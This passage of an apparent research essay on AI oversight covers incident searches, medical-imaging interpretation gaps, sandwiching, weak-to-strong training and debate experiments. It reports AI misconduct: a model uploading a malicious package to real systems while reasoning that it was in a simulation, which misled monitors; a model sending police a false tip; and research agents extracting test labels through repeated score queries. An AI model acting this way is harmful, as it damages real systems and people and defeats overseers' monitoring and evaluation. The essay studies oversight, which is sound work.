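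The three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs. Someone who opened 1,000 runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of picking at least one of the six. Each of the six contained at least ten hours of the model's work, so someone who opened one would still have had a long record to search.

Anthropic therefore had AI agents do the searching. In September it reported that the search had overlooked a set of transcripts of runs that also had internet access. Staff noticed them in August while gathering material for METR, an outside evaluator, and found a fourth incident, from January. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, picked out 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

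This is some evidence, though not strong, that few serious cases remain. A search that caught only 70% of such incidents would still find all four about a quarter of the time. The first scan would also miss any misconduct that left no sign of internet access.

The debate experiments avoid this difficulty by design. In the debates over stories hidden from the judge, both debaters had the whole text, and one of them was trying to expose the other. In Anthropic's search, nobody had read all the transcripts, and the hardest part was finding the few that mattered. An experiment could imitate that search by limiting how much both the debaters and the judge can read.

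A reviewer who finds the right transcript can still misread it. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 real systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. Anthropic tested new monitors that read such reasoning after the event. The monitors caught the other incidents but missed this one, because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

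Anthropic's staff had at first made a similar mistake. In July they wrote that Claude had believed the real systems were part of the exercise. In September they withdrew that claim, saying they should not have relied only on what the model had said about its beliefs. By then they had rerun the model from points in the middle of the transcript, with edits that made it clearer that the systems were real. It mostly continued the attack, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A log of an agent's work mixes records of its actions with its own account of them, and checking a quote from that account against the log confirms only that the model wrote it.

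Searches after the event also come late. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. It was in a test that had it make up and carry out tasks on randomly selected webpages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its logs on 28 September, 72 days later. The police criticised the delay, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

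Monitoring during a run can be faster than checking records afterward. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published at the end of August, describes a classifier that watches for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When the classifier flags an action, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It might not have stopped the false tip, because that test deliberately sent the model to live websites.

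## Data that humans can open but not interpret

An overseer who finds the right line of a log can usually understand it, but some data has no such line to find. A radiologist can study an X-ray for as long as they like and still miss a fact that an AI model detects in it almost without error. Medical images provide the best-documented cases of this interpretation gap because hospitals often hold a separate record of the fact, which researchers can use to check whether the AI was right.

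### What AI reads in medical images

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained standard image-recognition models to predict patients' self-reported race. They measured success by AUC, as Roger and colleagues did for their tampering detectors. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model scores 1. The models scored 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms. The paper gives no score for radiologists on the same images, but it describes a widespread belief among radiologists that the task is almost impossible.

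The patients' own statements confirmed the predictions, but closer study of the images did not reveal how the models made them. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build reached about 0.65. In most cases, the models did almost as well with one ninth of an X-ray as with the whole. When the researchers filtered out the larger structures and left only fine detail, the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the picture was an X-ray, but the models still performed well.

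A record can confirm a model's answer without showing what the model based it on. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* describes a similar test on ultrasound videos of the heart. Models predicted age and sex accurately, but they did worse on race and did not transfer well between institutions. They seemed to rely on other characteristics that happened to differ between racial groups. An overseer who checks a model only against local records could approve one that will fail elsewhere.

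An earlier version of the X-ray study, *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), warned that if a model used race to misclassify every Black patient, radiologists could not tell from the same images. The researchers also took a model they had trained only to detect disease, gave it a new final layer, and trained only that layer to predict race. The resulting model identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.86. The disease model therefore contained information about race that it had not been trained to learn, although this does not prove that it used the information in its diagnoses. The researchers could find this information only because they had race labels to train the new layer.

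Photographs of the retina, at the back of the eye, are a second case. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017) trained models on images from 284,335 patients and checked the predictions against patient data. The models identified sex with an AUC of 0.97. Their estimates of age were off by 3.26 years on average, compared with 7.06 years for always guessing the average age. They were weaker on smoking, with an AUC of 0.71, and on systolic blood pressure, with an average error of 11.35 mmHg, compared with 14.57 mmHg for always guessing the average.

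Poplin and colleagues did not test doctors, but *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, 2023) tested whether ophthalmologists could tell male retinas from female ones. Before any training, the 26 ophthalmologists did no better than chance, and no better than 31 people with no expertise.

In a 2025 case, experts could read part of the signal. EchoNext, a model from Columbia University and NewYork-Presbyterian, checks electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity, for structural heart disease such as a faulty valve. Doctors normally diagnose this with an ultrasound scan called an echocardiogram. Columbia DBMI's *AI Tool Designed To Catch Hidden Heart Disease Receives FDA Approval* reports that the developers trained EchoNext on more than 1.2 million pairs of ECGs and echocardiograms. On 3,200 ECGs, the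 model scored 77%, while 13 cardiologists scored 64%.

One of the researchers told Physics World that medical school had taught them an ECG could not reveal heart failure or valve disease. In one group of patients, EchoNext rated 9% as at high risk of undiagnosed disease. Of these, 55% later had a first echocardiogram, and almost three quarters of those scanned had disease, about twice the usual rate for a first scan.

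### Overseers without a record

In all these cases, information from outside the data the AI had read confirmed its answers. Patients had stated their race, hospitals and researchers had recorded age and sex, and an echocardiogram showed the valves. An overseer with only the image could not have distinguished a model that had found a real signal from one that gave confident but baseless answers.

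A partial record helps, but its gaps may not be random. Nearly half of the patients whom EchoNext rated as high-risk did not get the scan. If doctors tended to scan the patients who worried them most, disease would be less common among the rest, and the figure of three quarters would overstate the model's accuracy. *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease* (2026) points out that cost, access and referral habits affect who gets an echocardiogram. Once hospitals use the AI to help decide whom to scan, the patients it wrongly clears may never get the scan that would reveal the mistake.

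An overseer can sometimes check an AI's interpretation by waiting for the outcome. Poplin and colleagues trained a model to predict from retinal photographs whether patients would have a heart attack or other major cardiovascular event within five years. It reached an AUC of 0.70, close to the 0.72 of a standard European risk calculator, though the test included only 150 events. But a power plant operator cannot wait for an accident to find out whether the AI read the sensors correctly.

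Gichoya and colleagues recommend that developers audit how well their models perform for patients of each race, sex and age. Such an audit can expose harmful treatment of a group even if nobody can tell from the images how the model recognises the group's members. It requires each patient's correct diagnosis and group, so it too depends on information from outside the images.

### Testing whether a judge uses an image

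It is also hard to measure whether an overseer can use the data at all, as research on AI judges shows. *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) examines a common test of whether a judge relies on an image it is given. Researchers change the image so that the correct verdict changes, then check whether the judge's verdict changes too.

Suppose a judge must assess an argument which states that the tallest bar in a chart is blue, when it is actually red. The researchers edit the chart so that the tallest bar is blue, which makes the argument true. They leave the argument itself alone. Khanbayov and Kurban compare two measures:

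- **The Verdict Grounding Score (VGS)** is the share of cases in which the verdict changes after such an edit, minus the share in which it changes after a harmless re-encoding of the same image. A judge that ignores the image scores 0.
- **The grounded-error detection rate (GEDR)** uses only the original image. The judge scores a correct argument and a copy with one false visual claim, and the GEDR is the share of cases in which the correct one scores higher. A judge that ignores the image should succeed at most half the time.

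A low VGS can mean that the judge never used the image. It can also mean that the judge used the original image but its reading did not change with the edit. Khanbayov and Kurban call this ambiguity the *perceptibility confound*. Under their assumptions, the two measures together show how much of the low score comes from missed edits:

missed edits = GEDR − VGS − (verdict changes after re-encoding).

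For example, a judge might prefer the correct argument for 80 of 100 charts and change its verdict after 45 of the edits and 5 of the re-encodings. Its VGS would be 0.40, which looks mediocre, and its GEDR would be 0.80. The rates at which it reads the original and edited charts correctly would differ by 0.80 − 0.40 − 0.05 = 0.35.

They tested nine judges on four sets of images, mostly charts and visual illusions. The table gives each judge's average over the four sets.

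| Judge | VGS | GEDR | Missed edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-Vision | −0.01 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| InternVL3 | 0.21 | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| GPT-4o | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.46 | 0.65 | 0.14 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.13 |
| VisualPRM-8B | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.14 |

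The VGS was no higher than the GEDR in 35 of the 36 combinations of judge and image set. On the two larger sets, the typical judge read the edited detail about 54% as often as the original. In six combinations, the VGS was below 0.20 while the GEDR was above 0.5. Someone relying on the VGS alone might have discarded those judges for ignoring images they were in fact using.

Khanbayov and Kurban conclude that a low VGS means only that "the verdict did not follow this edit", and they recommend always reporting the GEDR beside it. The advice is sound, but the evidence that perception is to blame is weaker than the confound's name suggests. A judge may fail to perceive a change, or it may perceive the change and let its prior expectations override it, and the formula does not distinguish these cases. When the researchers varied the size of the edits to charts, three of the four judges they tested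 did not respond more often to larger edits.

In the most striking of the six cases, Llama-3.2-Vision had a GEDR of 1.00 and a VGS of 0.00 on 22 questions about maps. This result has another explanation, because the model's average score fell from 8.2 to 6.5 after the edits, but its scores rarely crossed the threshold between the two verdicts. The other five cases are also less certain than the word "certified" implies. Khanbayov and Kurban give no margins of error for the GEDR, and one judge reached a GEDR of 0.64 on the map questions without an image.

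The study is still relevant to the comparison with blind judges because it shows that access to an image does not determine how much a judge gets from it. Researchers could measure VGS and GEDR for human overseers too. A blind judge would be a good stand-in for an overseer who scored no better than chance on either measure, as the ophthalmologists probably would have when identifying patients' sex from retinal images before their training. It would be a poor stand-in for an overseer with a low VGS and a high GEDR, who can use the original data but misses some changes to it.

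### How an overseer can catch up

A blind judge models an overseer who has just opened the data and has no usable information from it. It cannot model what the overseer might do with the data next, because the judge has no data to work on.

The ophthalmologists in the 2023 study learned to read the signal. Delavari and colleagues used an AI model to find features that differed between male and female retinas, then taught the ophthalmologists to look for them. The ophthalmologists' performance rose by 2.63 standard deviations, a very large effect. *Leveraging AI to accelerate scientific discoveries*, a summary of the same work, lists features that also differed in new images. For example, male retinas had longer blood vessels with more branches, and a darker area around the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye.

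People can also learn without anyone telling them what to look for. In *Deep learning can be used to train naïve, nonprofessional observers*, Hegdé (2020) showed mammograms to people with no medical training and gave them feedback after each answer. They learned to detect certain visual patterns of cancer better than chance.

Another option is to build an instrument that turns the data into something people understand. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* describes a method that measures features such as the angles of retinal blood vessels, the shape of the optic disc and the colour around it. A simple statistical model used these measurements to identify the sex of young adults with an AUC of 0.78. That is well below the 0.97 that Poplin and colleagues achieved on other patients, but a person can check every measurement the simple model uses.

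Heat maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced a model, are a less reliable aid. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained to recognise sex from the retinas of people with diabetic eye disease, which reached an AUC of 0.75. The maps highlighted the centre of the retina in women and the optic disc and outer vessels in men, but could not show which features in those areas the model had used.

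An overseer may also be able to check a single value that the AI cites. If a model classifies a retina as male and cites an unusually dark area around the optic disc, an ophthalmologist can measure how dark it is, even if they could not have guessed the patient's sex. This check exposes an invented measurement but does not establish that darkness indicates a male retina, which researchers had to learn from images of patients whose sex they knew. It also works only if the model can cite something measurable. Gichoya and colleagues could not isolate any such feature for race in X-rays.

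The training and the measuring instrument also required known answers. Overseers who have known answers for some cases can therefore improve in ways that a blind judge cannot, so an experiment with blind judges will underestimate these overseers. Overseers who have never had a known answer are much closer to the blind judge. A drone operator with a stream of laser points belongs to the first group, because they can check the points against a camera picture or walk over to the obstacle.

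### False confidence from looking

An overseer who looks at data they cannot interpret may believe they have checked it. A blind judge is less likely to make this mistake, because it cannot see the data and experimenters can tell it so.

The evidence about people is indirect. According to Gichoya and colleagues, many radiologists assumed that most imaging tasks had nothing to do with race. Their experience with a vast number of X-rays could not support that assumption, because the images would have looked the same to them whether or not a model was using race.

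In the EchoNext trial, the cardiologists' score rose from 64% to only 69% when they also received the AI's results, according to NewYork-Presbyterian. The AI alone scored 77%, so the cardiologists must have rejected at least a tenth of its correct readings (0.08 ÷ 0.77). A judge who had never seen an ECG would have scored 77% by accepting every reading. AJMC (2025) quotes the researchers as saying that the AI's advantage over cardiologists who had its results "warrants further exploration".

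This is the danger in the earlier pump example, where an operator who half understands the data wrongly reverses honest reports. The cardiologists may have trusted their own reading of the ECG too much, or they may have had reasonable doubts about an unfamiliar program, and the scores cannot show which.

Khanbayov and Kurban found a possible parallel in AI judges. The four general-purpose commercial models changed their verdicts in 77% of cases when a blank replaced the image, but in only 57% when an unrelated image replaced it. They seem to have reacted partly to whether there was a picture, as a person might feel reassured by a screen full of readings. But a blank image is also a good reason to withhold approval. The four general-purpose open models also showed the opposite pattern, changing their verdicts in 24% of cases for a blank and 41% for an unrelated image.

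Researchers could test this directly by giving two groups of people the same AI reports and showing only one group the underlying data, after confirming that nobody in either group could interpret it. If the group that saw the data was more confident than the other group but no more accurate, seeing the data would have given them false assurance.

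## Sandwiching: experiments built on a gap in capability

Radiologists who cannot tell a patient's race from an X-ray have the whole image, so they lack an ability rather than information. Sandwiching experiments deliberately create this kind of gap by having people supervise a model that is better than they are at a task.

### The original proposal

Ajeya Cotra proposed sandwiching experiments in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). GPT-3, a leading language model at the time, had absorbed far more about illnesses and treatments than most people know, but when asked for medical advice, it tended to answer like a random person on the internet. Cotra asked how people with less medical knowledge could get the best advice GPT-3 was able to give, and how they would know they had it.

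Some very capable models are unsuitable for sandwiching experiments. AlphaGo Zero plays Go better than any person, but its developers did not need human judgment to train it, because the rules determine who has won. Cotra wanted tasks without such a score, like giving advice or translating. In one example, developers first train a model to translate between English and French with feedback from people who are fluent in both. People who know only one of the languages then try to produce an equally good translator. In a reply to a comment, Cotra agreed that the experts and their data must play no part in this second stage, so the translator trained with their feedback serves only as a benchmark.

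A follow-up to the proposal listed four things that a sandwiching project needs:

1. A reliable way to measure success, such as the verdicts of experts.
2. A model that can do the task better than the people who supervise it.
3. Room for improvement. Ordinary training on those people's feedback should give poor results, mainly because the feedback rewards the wrong things and not because the model is too weak.
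4. A plausible plan for doing better.

The main example was a model that answers questions about a long document, trained by people who each see only about 200 tokens of it. The researcher who drew up the list gave this project 5 out of 5 for measurement, because people who read the whole document can check the answers. It got only 3 for the model's superiority, which came entirely from an artificial restriction on the people, and 2 for room for improvement, because a model trained on short documents might already do well on long ones.

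Sandwiching has therefore included access gaps almost from the beginning. The people in this example may read as well as the model does, but they have access to less of the text. Under the suggested plan, one model would pick the quote that best supported an answer, and another would judge whether it did. This plan resembles the debates over hidden stories and has the same weakness as the verified quotes in those debates.

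### People with an unreliable assistant

Bowman and colleagues put a simplified version of Cotra's proposal into practice with two sets of multiple-choice questions. One was MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions from high-school to professional level. The other was QuALITY, where participants had five minutes for a story that normally takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. The assistant was a chat model with 52 billion parameters, and for QuALITY it received the full story. Participants could ask it anything and restart the conversation at any time.

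Five people worked on each task. They answered 100 questions with the assistant and then a different 100 without it. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY with a time limit |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Four people alone, by weighted vote | 66.0 | 50.0 |
| The model alone, asked directly | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| The model alone, using the best of 20 chains of reasoning | 65.6 | 66.9 |
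| One person with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Four people with the model, by weighted vote | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

On both tasks, people using the model scored on average about 10 points higher than the model's best result alone. Bowman and colleagues excluded one participant per task from these averages because these participants had no gap in capability for the model to fill. One scored 84% on MMLU without help, and the other scored 89% on QuALITY within the time limit. Excluding them was reasonable for a sandwiching experiment, but it leaves little evidence about people who might have done worse with the model than alone.

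The two tasks limited participants in different ways. On MMLU, they had the complete question but often lacked the knowledge to answer it. On QuALITY, most of them could probably have found the answer if they had had time to read the story. The time limit mainly restricted their access to the text, much as an overseer may not have time to read all of a long log.

Participants also checked the assistant differently on the two tasks. With QuALITY, they asked it for a quote and looked for the quote in the story, or searched for an unusual term it had mentioned, such as "radium gun". With MMLU, they had nothing to look up, so some asked for definitions and individual facts before asking the whole question. Others asked whether each option was true or false, restarting the conversation each time, and looked for contradictions. A judge who has never seen an image relies on the same kind of consistency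 check.

The difference may have affected how well participants knew when they were right. Bowman and colleagues measured calibration error, the average difference between how confident people were and how often they were correct. With the assistant, it fell from 17 points to 7 on QuALITY but rose from 6 to 12 on MMLU. People may become overconfident when an assistant tells them things they cannot check, but four people per task are too few to establish this, and the tasks differ in other ways.

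The experiment made oversight easier than it would be in practice. Participants learned the correct answer after every question, which could have taught them when to trust the assistant. However, their accuracy rose by only 0.7 points on average between the first and second halves of the assisted questions. Cotra had proposed that participants train the model, but here they only talked to it. Nobody had told the assistant to mislead them, but it still made plausible false claims, which participants sometimes accepted with high confidence.

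### Models in both roles

Bowman estimated that setting up a sandwiching experiment with enough people usually takes several weeks, and in 2022 proposed replacing the human non-expert with a deliberately weak model so that researchers could test an idea within hours.

In one version, a small model judges a debate between two larger ones about exam questions. In another, the judge has a short context window and questions a model with a longer one. Both have access to the same long document, but the judge cannot read it all at once. The experimenter tells the judge that the other model is not always reliable and to question it closely. The first version creates a capability gap, while the second mostly restricts how much the judge can read, as the time limit did for people.

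Bowman warned that if similar models fill both roles, their goals may not conflict. Suppose the weak model alone gets 60% of questions right, the strong one gets 90%, and both are trying to answer correctly. The weak model can then score 90% by accepting every answer the strong one gives. The experiment would suggest that oversight is unnecessary, but only because the strong model had no reason to mislead.

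Debate creates conflict by making one model argue for a wrong answer, and in Kenton and colleagues' consultancies the model argued for a wrong answer half the time. Bowman wanted a source of conflict that would also work for other methods, and thought the warning in the long-document version would probably be too fragile.

A reader suggested an experiment in which a strong chess program advises a weaker one, but sometimes recommends a random move or one that loses in a way the weaker program cannot detect. Bowman was not sure that learning from such an unreliable adviser is specifically an alignment problem. The random version probably isn't, since the weaker program only has to filter out noise. The version with hidden losing moves is closer to an alignment problem, because the bad advice exploits the weaker program's blind spots.

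Another reader objected that multiple-choice questions avoid the hardest part of supervision, because a judge who picks between two answers never has to convey what they want to the model. A person who wants a good essay has to do this, even though the model may write better than they do.

### Training on a weak model's labels

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied a different use of weak supervision at OpenAI. Their small model did not question the larger one or judge its arguments. It only supplied labels for training, in three steps:

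1. They trained a small model on correct answers, then had it label new examples. This was the weak supervisor.
2. They trained a large model, the student, on those labels, including the wrong ones.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find out how well it could do. Its score was the ceiling.

Their measure of success was the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

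For example, if the supervisor gets 70% of answers right, the student 75% and the ceiling model 90%, the PGR is 5/20, or 25%. A student that only matched its supervisor would have a PGR of 0.

A student model can do better than its supervisor because it has already learned a lot from pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text. A model that can write complicated code probably has some internal representation of whether code does what the user asked. The supervisor's labels may only need to train the student to use this representation, and they can do that even when many of them are wrong.

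Burns and colleagues tested this with models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took millions of times more computing power to pretrain than the smallest.

| Task | PGR with ordinary training | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often above 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers, even against the labels. With the smallest supervisor and largest student, the median PGR rose from about 25% to nearly 80% |
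| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, and sometimes above 40% when the models were closer in size | Training a series of models of increasing size, each on labels from the one before |
| Predicting which of several chatbot answers people prefer | Usually about 10% | More training on conversations without the ratings, which raised PGR by about 10 to 20% |

The poor result on predicting human preferences matters most for oversight, because developers use these predictions as rewards when they train chatbots. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary human feedback may work badly for superhuman models unless developers find better methods.

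### Two differences from the real problem

Burns and colleagues named two ways in which their experiment might make the problem look too easy.

The first is that future models may be much better at copying their supervisors' mistakes. A model trained on human writing learns to predict what people think, so it could become a human simulator like the one in the vault. The students in this experiment had no comparable training in predicting what a small language model would say.

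The students still copied some of their supervisors' errors. A student that always answered correctly would agree with its supervisor as often as the supervisor was right. The students agreed more often than that, although larger students agreed less than smaller ones. With more training, they could come closer to copying every predictable mistake, as Friedl and colleagues' theorem describes. Burns and colleagues found that students began to overfit to the wrong labels before finishing one pass through the training data. Stopping at the best moment helped considerably, but finding that moment required the correct answers. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also recommends against training the student for too long.

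The second difference is that the students may have seen similar tasks in pretraining. The internet is full of simple science questions with human answers, whereas a superhuman model might have worked out important facts that nobody wrote down, and these could be harder to draw out.

Burns and colleagues tested this with image models. They used labels from AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to train a simple classifier on top of DINO, a model that had learned from unlabeled images. The PGR was about 40 to 60%. A weak supervisor can therefore draw out knowledge even when the student's earlier training included no labeled examples of the task. But the contents of a photograph are fairly obvious things for an image model to learn, and the facts that matter to an overseer may be less obvious.

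### What researchers have found since

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) provides indirect evidence about copying. The researchers tested methods for getting true answers from a model with no labels, or with labels only for easier questions. In one test, the model had to tell a correct solution to a maths problem from an incorrect one. The researchers picked one of the two solutions at random and added a character who agreed with it. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Adding extra punctuation to the chosen solution usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense usually lowered it by less than 2.

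In another test, they asked whether political statements were accurate. Nearly all the methods produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. A model can therefore learn an easily noticed feature, including somebody's opinion, instead of the one its developers want. Canavan and colleagues did not test weak-to-strong training, but they point out that it uses similar techniques. Rewarding a student model for confidence seems especially risky, because the student may be most confident about what people believe.

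A method can also fail because the model does not connect the question with the intended concept. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which the model had to pick the better of two poems, where "better" meant the one that mentioned the sun. The model was not told this rule, and the method did no better than guessing. Burns and colleagues suspected a milder version of this problem in their worst result, since pretrained models may have no clear concept of which chatbot answer people would prefer.

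Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined hundreds of versions of two families of language models, saved at different points in pretraining, in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. The models began to outperform their supervisors only later in pretraining, after a fairly sharp transition. Success also correlated with how clearly a model represented concepts as directions in its internal activations.

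This confirms that pretraining matters, but it does not resolve the concern about knowledge that nobody wrote down, because longer pretraining gives a model both better general concepts and more examples of the tasks researchers later test it on. The DINO result is better evidence that a student can succeed without such examples, although it comes from images.

The largest improvement in PGR came from AI agents. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a supervisor with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a task about preferences between chatbot answers, and reached a PGR of 23%. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 97% within five days, for about $18,000. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and coding tasks, but another of their methods that the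 researchers tested worked on mathematics and not on code.

The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the resulting PGR, which depends on the correct answers. Some worked out the labels of individual test questions by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. A real overseer would have no answer key, so they could not search for a method this way and would have to reuse one that agents had found on other tasks. When Wen, Qiu and colleagues tried one of the best methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, it improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within noise. They suspect they had not found the right way to elicit the model's preferences, so a better attempt might succeed.

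### Experts, errors and small models

Someone has to know the correct answers at the end of a sandwiching experiment. If experts supply them by doing the task better than the model, the model is not superhuman at that task. An oversight method that works in such an experiment may fail once the model surpasses the experts, who could then no longer detect the failure.

Records can sometimes take the experts' place. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* includes a task in which a model reads two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and picks the one by the man. Pretrained models do this far better than people, but researchers can still check the answers because the dataset records each author's gender. Retinal photographs would work the same way. Such tasks let researchers test supervision of a model that really is superhuman, at least in one narrow respect. However, they only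 work for facts that somebody has recorded, which excludes questions such as whether a new million-line program is safe to run.

A weak model may also make different errors from a person, even if it makes the same number. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) offers an explanation for how a student that starts at 60% accuracy can reach 75% by learning from a supervisor with 70%. The two know different things, so the student can learn from the supervisor while keeping some of what it already knew. The student's gain therefore depends on which questions the supervisor gets wrong, as well as how many.

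Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, work this out for a simple class of students, whose predictions depend linearly on the labels. They split a supervisor's error *e* into a part that the student is able to represent, *e*₁, and a part that it is not, *e*₂. The student inherits the first and filters out the second. The average squared errors are

supervisor: ‖*e*₁‖² + ‖*e*₂‖²

student: *A* + ‖*e*₁‖²,

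where *A* is the error that the student would have even with perfect labels. Suppose *A* is 2 and the supervisor's error is 5. If 1 of the 5 belongs to the part that the student can represent, the student's error is 3, which is better than the supervisor's. If 4 of the 5 belong to it, the student's error is 6. So a small model that is exactly as accurate as a human labeler could still be a bad substitute for one. Li and Cai prove that unlabeled data cannot always reveal which case applies, even in unlimited amounts, though correct labels for some examples can.

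Some ways of reducing these errors also depend on the supervisor being a model. *Trust Functions* (2026) describes a program that reads a weak model's activations to predict which of its labels are correct, and trains the student only on the labels it predicts are correct. Developers cannot read a human labeler's activations, so they would have to predict the errors from something else, such as how confident the labeler felt.

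Finally, a small model is usually worse at everything. The operator at the power plant may be unable to interpret vibration data, but they understand what a pump does, remember what the AI reported an hour ago and can follow an argument about a faulty sensor. A very small language model may fail at all of these. If it accepts a false report, the experimenter cannot tell whether the vibration data or another weakness was the cause, and may conclude that oversight is harder than it would be for the operator. The experimenter could avoid this by using an able model as a blind judge, withholding only the vibration data. The results would then be too optimistic for an overseer who also reasons less well than the AI.

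## The same oversight methods tested under each gap

Debate usually improves the verdicts of judges who lack the data. For judges who have all the data but are less able than the debaters, its effect ranges from large gains to small losses. Several experiments help explain the difference, although few changed only one gap at a time.

### Nine sets of questions, three with a hidden article

Kenton and colleagues made the broadest comparison. They took 128 questions from each of nine benchmarks and gave every question two possible answers. The benchmarks fall into three groups:

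- **Hidden article.** In three benchmarks, the debaters had a text that the judge did not. It was a story from QuALITY, a Wikipedia article or an expert's explanation of a hard science question.
- **Same text for everyone.** Five benchmarks covered exam questions, school maths, formal logic, common misconceptions and hard science questions. The judge had the same information as the debaters and could differ from them only in ability.
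- **Same image for everyone.** The last benchmark was MMMU. The judge saw the image, so this was not a test of a blind judge like the one in Adhikari and Lapata's debates.

Gemini 1.5 Pro played both debaters, who argued for three rounds with up to 150 words per turn. The table compares four judges' accuracy after a debate with their accuracy when answering alone. Each p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if debate had no effect.

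| Judge | Article hidden from the judge | Same text for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, the weakest | No better with debate | Worse with debate |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No clear difference (p = 0.10) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, the same model as the debaters | Better | Worse |

Only Gemini 1.5 Pro could read images. On MMMU, its accuracy after debates did not clearly differ from its accuracy alone (p = 0.11).

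Debate beat consultancy in all three groups, but Kenton and colleagues admit that consultancy was easy to beat because the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time. When the article was available, every judge did best by simply reading it. An overseer who can obtain and understand the data should therefore read it first.

The hard science questions appear in both text groups, so they offer the closest thing to a direct comparison of the two gaps. In the hidden-article version, however, the debaters get the correct answer and the reasons for it from the expert's explanation. They therefore have information the judge lacks and also know more than the debaters in the other version.

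Kenton and colleagues also looked at cases where the consultant argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. The consultant chose correctly on 88% of the hidden-article questions. Judges were more accurate on these questions overall after hearing the consultant alone than after a debate, but when the consultant was wrong, they did much better if an opponent objected. An overseer choosing between the two methods therefore needs some idea of how often the model is wrong.

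### What a hidden article leaves untested

Kenton and colleagues expect future AI to surpass people in ability as well as in access to information. A judge who could answer easily after reading one article does not represent that situation. Questions about a story may also give debaters little chance to expose flaws in each other's reasoning, which is how debate is supposed to help.

They support this with two results from Khan and colleagues' debates over hidden stories. Extra rounds did not make judges more accurate, and judges who received only the verified quotes did better than those who also received the arguments. Most of the benefit may therefore have come from the quotes and the software that checked them. Kenton and colleagues doubt that people overseeing superhuman AI will have a comparable tool.

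*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) argues the opposite. A judge that has only the transcript must decide on the quality of the arguments, so the outcome depends more on the debaters' reasoning. This is a good reason to hide the text when comparing debaters, but a weaker reason to expect the same results from an overseer who has the text and cannot follow the reasoning. Kenton and colleagues' objection has less force when the overseer lacks the data.

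The judges' mistakes also differ between the two settings. Kenton and colleagues examined 12 logic debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged wrongly. In 11, the judge had made a logical error, often even though the losing debater had pointed out the flaw in its opponent's argument. In Michael and colleagues' human debates over hidden stories, judges often erred because the honest debater had left out important evidence. Better debaters would help with missing evidence, but they may not help a judge who ignores a correct objection.

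Consistent with this, Kenton and colleagues also found that stronger debaters led to more accurate verdicts on hidden-article questions, but made less difference when everyone had the same text. They suggest that judges without the article depend more on what the debaters tell them.

They also suspect that their judges were unused to judging debates, since developers mostly train and test models on answering questions directly. A separate experiment supports this. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, after training to judge debates between more capable models with no text hidden, were each about 6 percentage points more accurate than copies trained on the same questions without debates. The experimenters called those copies "blind" judges, although the copies lacked only the debates.

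### When a critic helps a judge who can see everything

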